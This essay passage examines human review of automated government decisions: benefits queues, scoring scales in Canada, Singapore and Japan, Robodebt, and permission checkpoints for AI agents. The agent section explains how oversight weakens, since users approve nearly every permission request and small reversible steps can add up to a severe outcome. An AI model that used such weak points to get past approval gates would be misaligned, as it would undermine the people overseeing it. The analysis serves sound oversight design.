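An office could apply different rules to different answers, as *AllotNet* does for humanitarian aid, instead of scoring its system. Under such a rule, a benefits office's software could approve a claim or pass it to a caseworker, but only the caseworker could refuse it. Stopping an existing payment would count as a refusal.

The number of caseworkers needed depends on how many claims the software queues. Suppose the office receives 10,000 claims a month, and the software approves 8,000 and queues 2,000. If each queued claim takes a caseworker half an hour, the office needs 1,000 hours of work a month, or about seven full-time caseworkers. Reviewing every claim would take about 36.

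If the office employs only four, they can handle about 1,120 cases a month, and the queue grows by 880. After six months, more than 5,000 people are waiting. The new applicants among them receive no payment while they wait, just as if they had been refused, so the rule needs a deadline, perhaps with a provisional payment when the office misses it.

Automatically approving humanitarian aid is harder to justify when there isn't enough for everyone. If an agency has 5,000 food parcels and its software approves the first 5,000 families who clearly qualify, the families still in the queue get nothing, even though no person decided to refuse them. In these cases, people need to review how the software ranks all the applicants, including the ones it would approve.

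Caseworkers may also learn to treat a claim's presence in the queue as a warning, like the unexplained flags in the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal. A caseworker would do better if she knew why the software hadn't approved a claim, and if her queue included a few ordinary claims that the software would have approved.

### Approval rules for AI agents

The Japanese ministries define an AI agent as a system that perceives its environment and acts autonomously to achieve a goal. A benefits office might assign an agent to resolve a suspicious claim, and the agent might read the file, write to the employer, correct the wage record and stop the payments. The office must then control dozens of small actions instead of one decision.

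A common approach divides an AI agent's actions by whether they can be undone. The agent may read and draft freely, because a bad draft does no harm until somebody sends it. It must ask a person before making a payment, sending a letter or permanently deleting data. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (January 2026) recommends human approval at such checkpoints, both for irreversible actions and for high-stakes ones such as final decisions in health care. It also advises organisations to audit whether the oversight works, since people who receive too many approval requests stop reading them.

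In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved 93% of permission requests. Most of these requests may have been harmless, so the figure doesn't show that users failed to read them. But a person who has approved nearly every request has little reason to expect trouble in the next one.

Many users stop approving individual actions. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Yet experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users. In Baum and Laux's terms, they had replaced a gate with a switch. They may have supervised better this way because they were watching the work instead of answering prompts. But programmers can usually restore earlier code, so this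 approach may not suit decisions that are harder to reverse, such as one that makes a family lose its flat.

The same research suggests that requiring human approval for irreversible actions need not be a burden. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public interface looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A person who approved only those would see eight requests per 1,000 actions and would have time to read each one.

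It can be hard to decide what counts as reversible. The office can undo a stopped payment in its database with one click, but that doesn't reverse the effect on a claimant whose rent has already come due. Small actions can also combine into a large one. An agent that corrects an address, marks a letter as delivered and records that the claimant didn't reply has taken three reversible steps, which together may lead to a finding of fraud. An office should therefore classify actions by what happens to the claimant if a mistake goes unnoticed for a month, not by whether the software can undo them.

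### Severe decisions and unhelpful reviewers

Apart from Japan's 2019 list, these scales mostly measure how bad a mistake would be. Under the review rule, severity is only one consideration. A scale based on severity alone would give the final word to the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city, even though most of them did worse than their tool.

Severity is also a poor guide to whether a decision involves an open value judgement. German law prevents full automation of decisions on small, discretionary hardship payments, but in Canada such a decision might score too few points to require human participation.

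Defenders of the scales can answer that departments have to choose a level before the system exists. Government of Canada guidance tells them to complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase, when they can estimate how severe the consequences might be but can't measure how often a reviewer will correct the software. People may also be entitled to a human decision in serious matters, even if it is no more accurate. If so, a scale based on severity requires human participation in the right decisions.

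That is a good argument for using severity to set the starting level, but a weaker one for never checking the result. Canada's 2024 proposal would have made departments record overrides and complaints and act on what they learn. An office could go further and compare different amounts of review, as the Swedish clinics in the MASAI trial compared one radiologist with two. If the comparison showed that caseworkers at Level III add mistakes, the office would know that it needs better caseworkers, or more time for each case, before it can claim that their involvement protects anyone.

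### Who sets the level

Canadian departments score their own systems, and a department that wants to save staff time has a reason to prefer a low score. Under the instructions, a department that doesn't know the right answer to a question also has to choose the lowest-scoring one. Suppose the benefits office's software deserves 92 points, or 54%, which puts it at Level III, but the office can't answer questions worth 12 of those points. The software then scores 80 points, or 47%, and drops to Level II. Giving unknown answers the highest score would err toward a higher level instead, and would encourage the office to find the answers.

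A department decides largely on its own whether a system belongs at Level II or Level III, which is the decision that matters most to claimants. Departments must, however, publish their assessments, outside experts review systems above Level I, and ministers approve those at Level IV. Defenders can also say that a department knows its own programme best, and that a central body would need years to assess hundreds of systems.

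Publishing information about AI systems helps only if outsiders can learn what the staff who work with them do. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) examined all 409 systems in the federal AI register that Canada released in November 2025. It found that 86% were for internal use, and that the entries described technical capabilities but left out the discretion, training and handling of uncertainty that staff needed to run the systems. The government calls this register an early version, assembled from existing documents, so later editions may be better. For now, a claimant can learn from the register that a system exists, but often can't learn whether someone with enough time to consider her case will review it.

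In Singapore and Japan, organisations choose the level of human participation themselves, and nobody has to approve their choice. The EU Act sets the firmest rules, because the legislature wrote the list of high-risk uses. But the developer still judges first whether its system qualifies for the exemption for preparatory tasks.

### Small decisions that add up

A scale that is applied to one decision at a time can miss a large combined loss. Suppose a faulty formula takes 4 euros a month from each of 200,000 claimants. Each loss is trivial, so the system seems to belong clearly at Level I, but together the claimants lose 9.6 million euros a year. Having a person review each case wouldn't help much, since few people would investigate a loss of 4 euros. Someone who compares total payments with what the law requires could find the fault in an afternoon.

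The Canadian questionnaire asks about effects on communities as well as individuals, and the Government of Canada advises departments to update the assessment more often when a system handles many cases. A careful assessor could therefore give the faulty formula a higher score. But the office needs an auditor, and Level III would instead add a caseworker to every decision.

Small decisions can also add up for one person. One office might cut a mother's payment by 30 euros, another delay her bus pass, and a third fine her for the appointment she then misses. Each office scores only its own system, so each can accurately report a minor, reversible effect. Only somebody who sees all three decisions would notice that she is falling behind on her rent. None of the four scales makes anyone responsible for looking at the decisions together, though a caseworker who is allowed to see her whole situation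 might do so.

### Too many cases for anyone to review

Robodebt issued up to 20,000 notices a week. At ten minutes each, checking them would take about 3,300 hours, or 95 people working 35 hours a week. If a scale requires a person to check every decision and the office hires only ten people, they will have about one minute per notice and will end up rubber-stamping them.

Singapore's framework accepts that nobody can review each case in high-speed trading. Robodebt was different because the Australian government chose its pace, and debts up to five years old did not require it. An office could limit the software to as many accusations as its staff can properly check. Five caseworkers spending ten minutes on each could handle about 1,000 a week. Some fraud would go undetected for longer, and the office would have to decide which cases to pursue, as Australian officials did before Robodebt.

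Human review before a decision takes effect works where a delay does little harm. But a bank that suspects a card payment is fraudulent has a second or two to block it, which is too little time for an employee to decide. A person can only review the block afterwards, so the bank has to make it short and easy to lift, and keep someone available by phone who can lift it.
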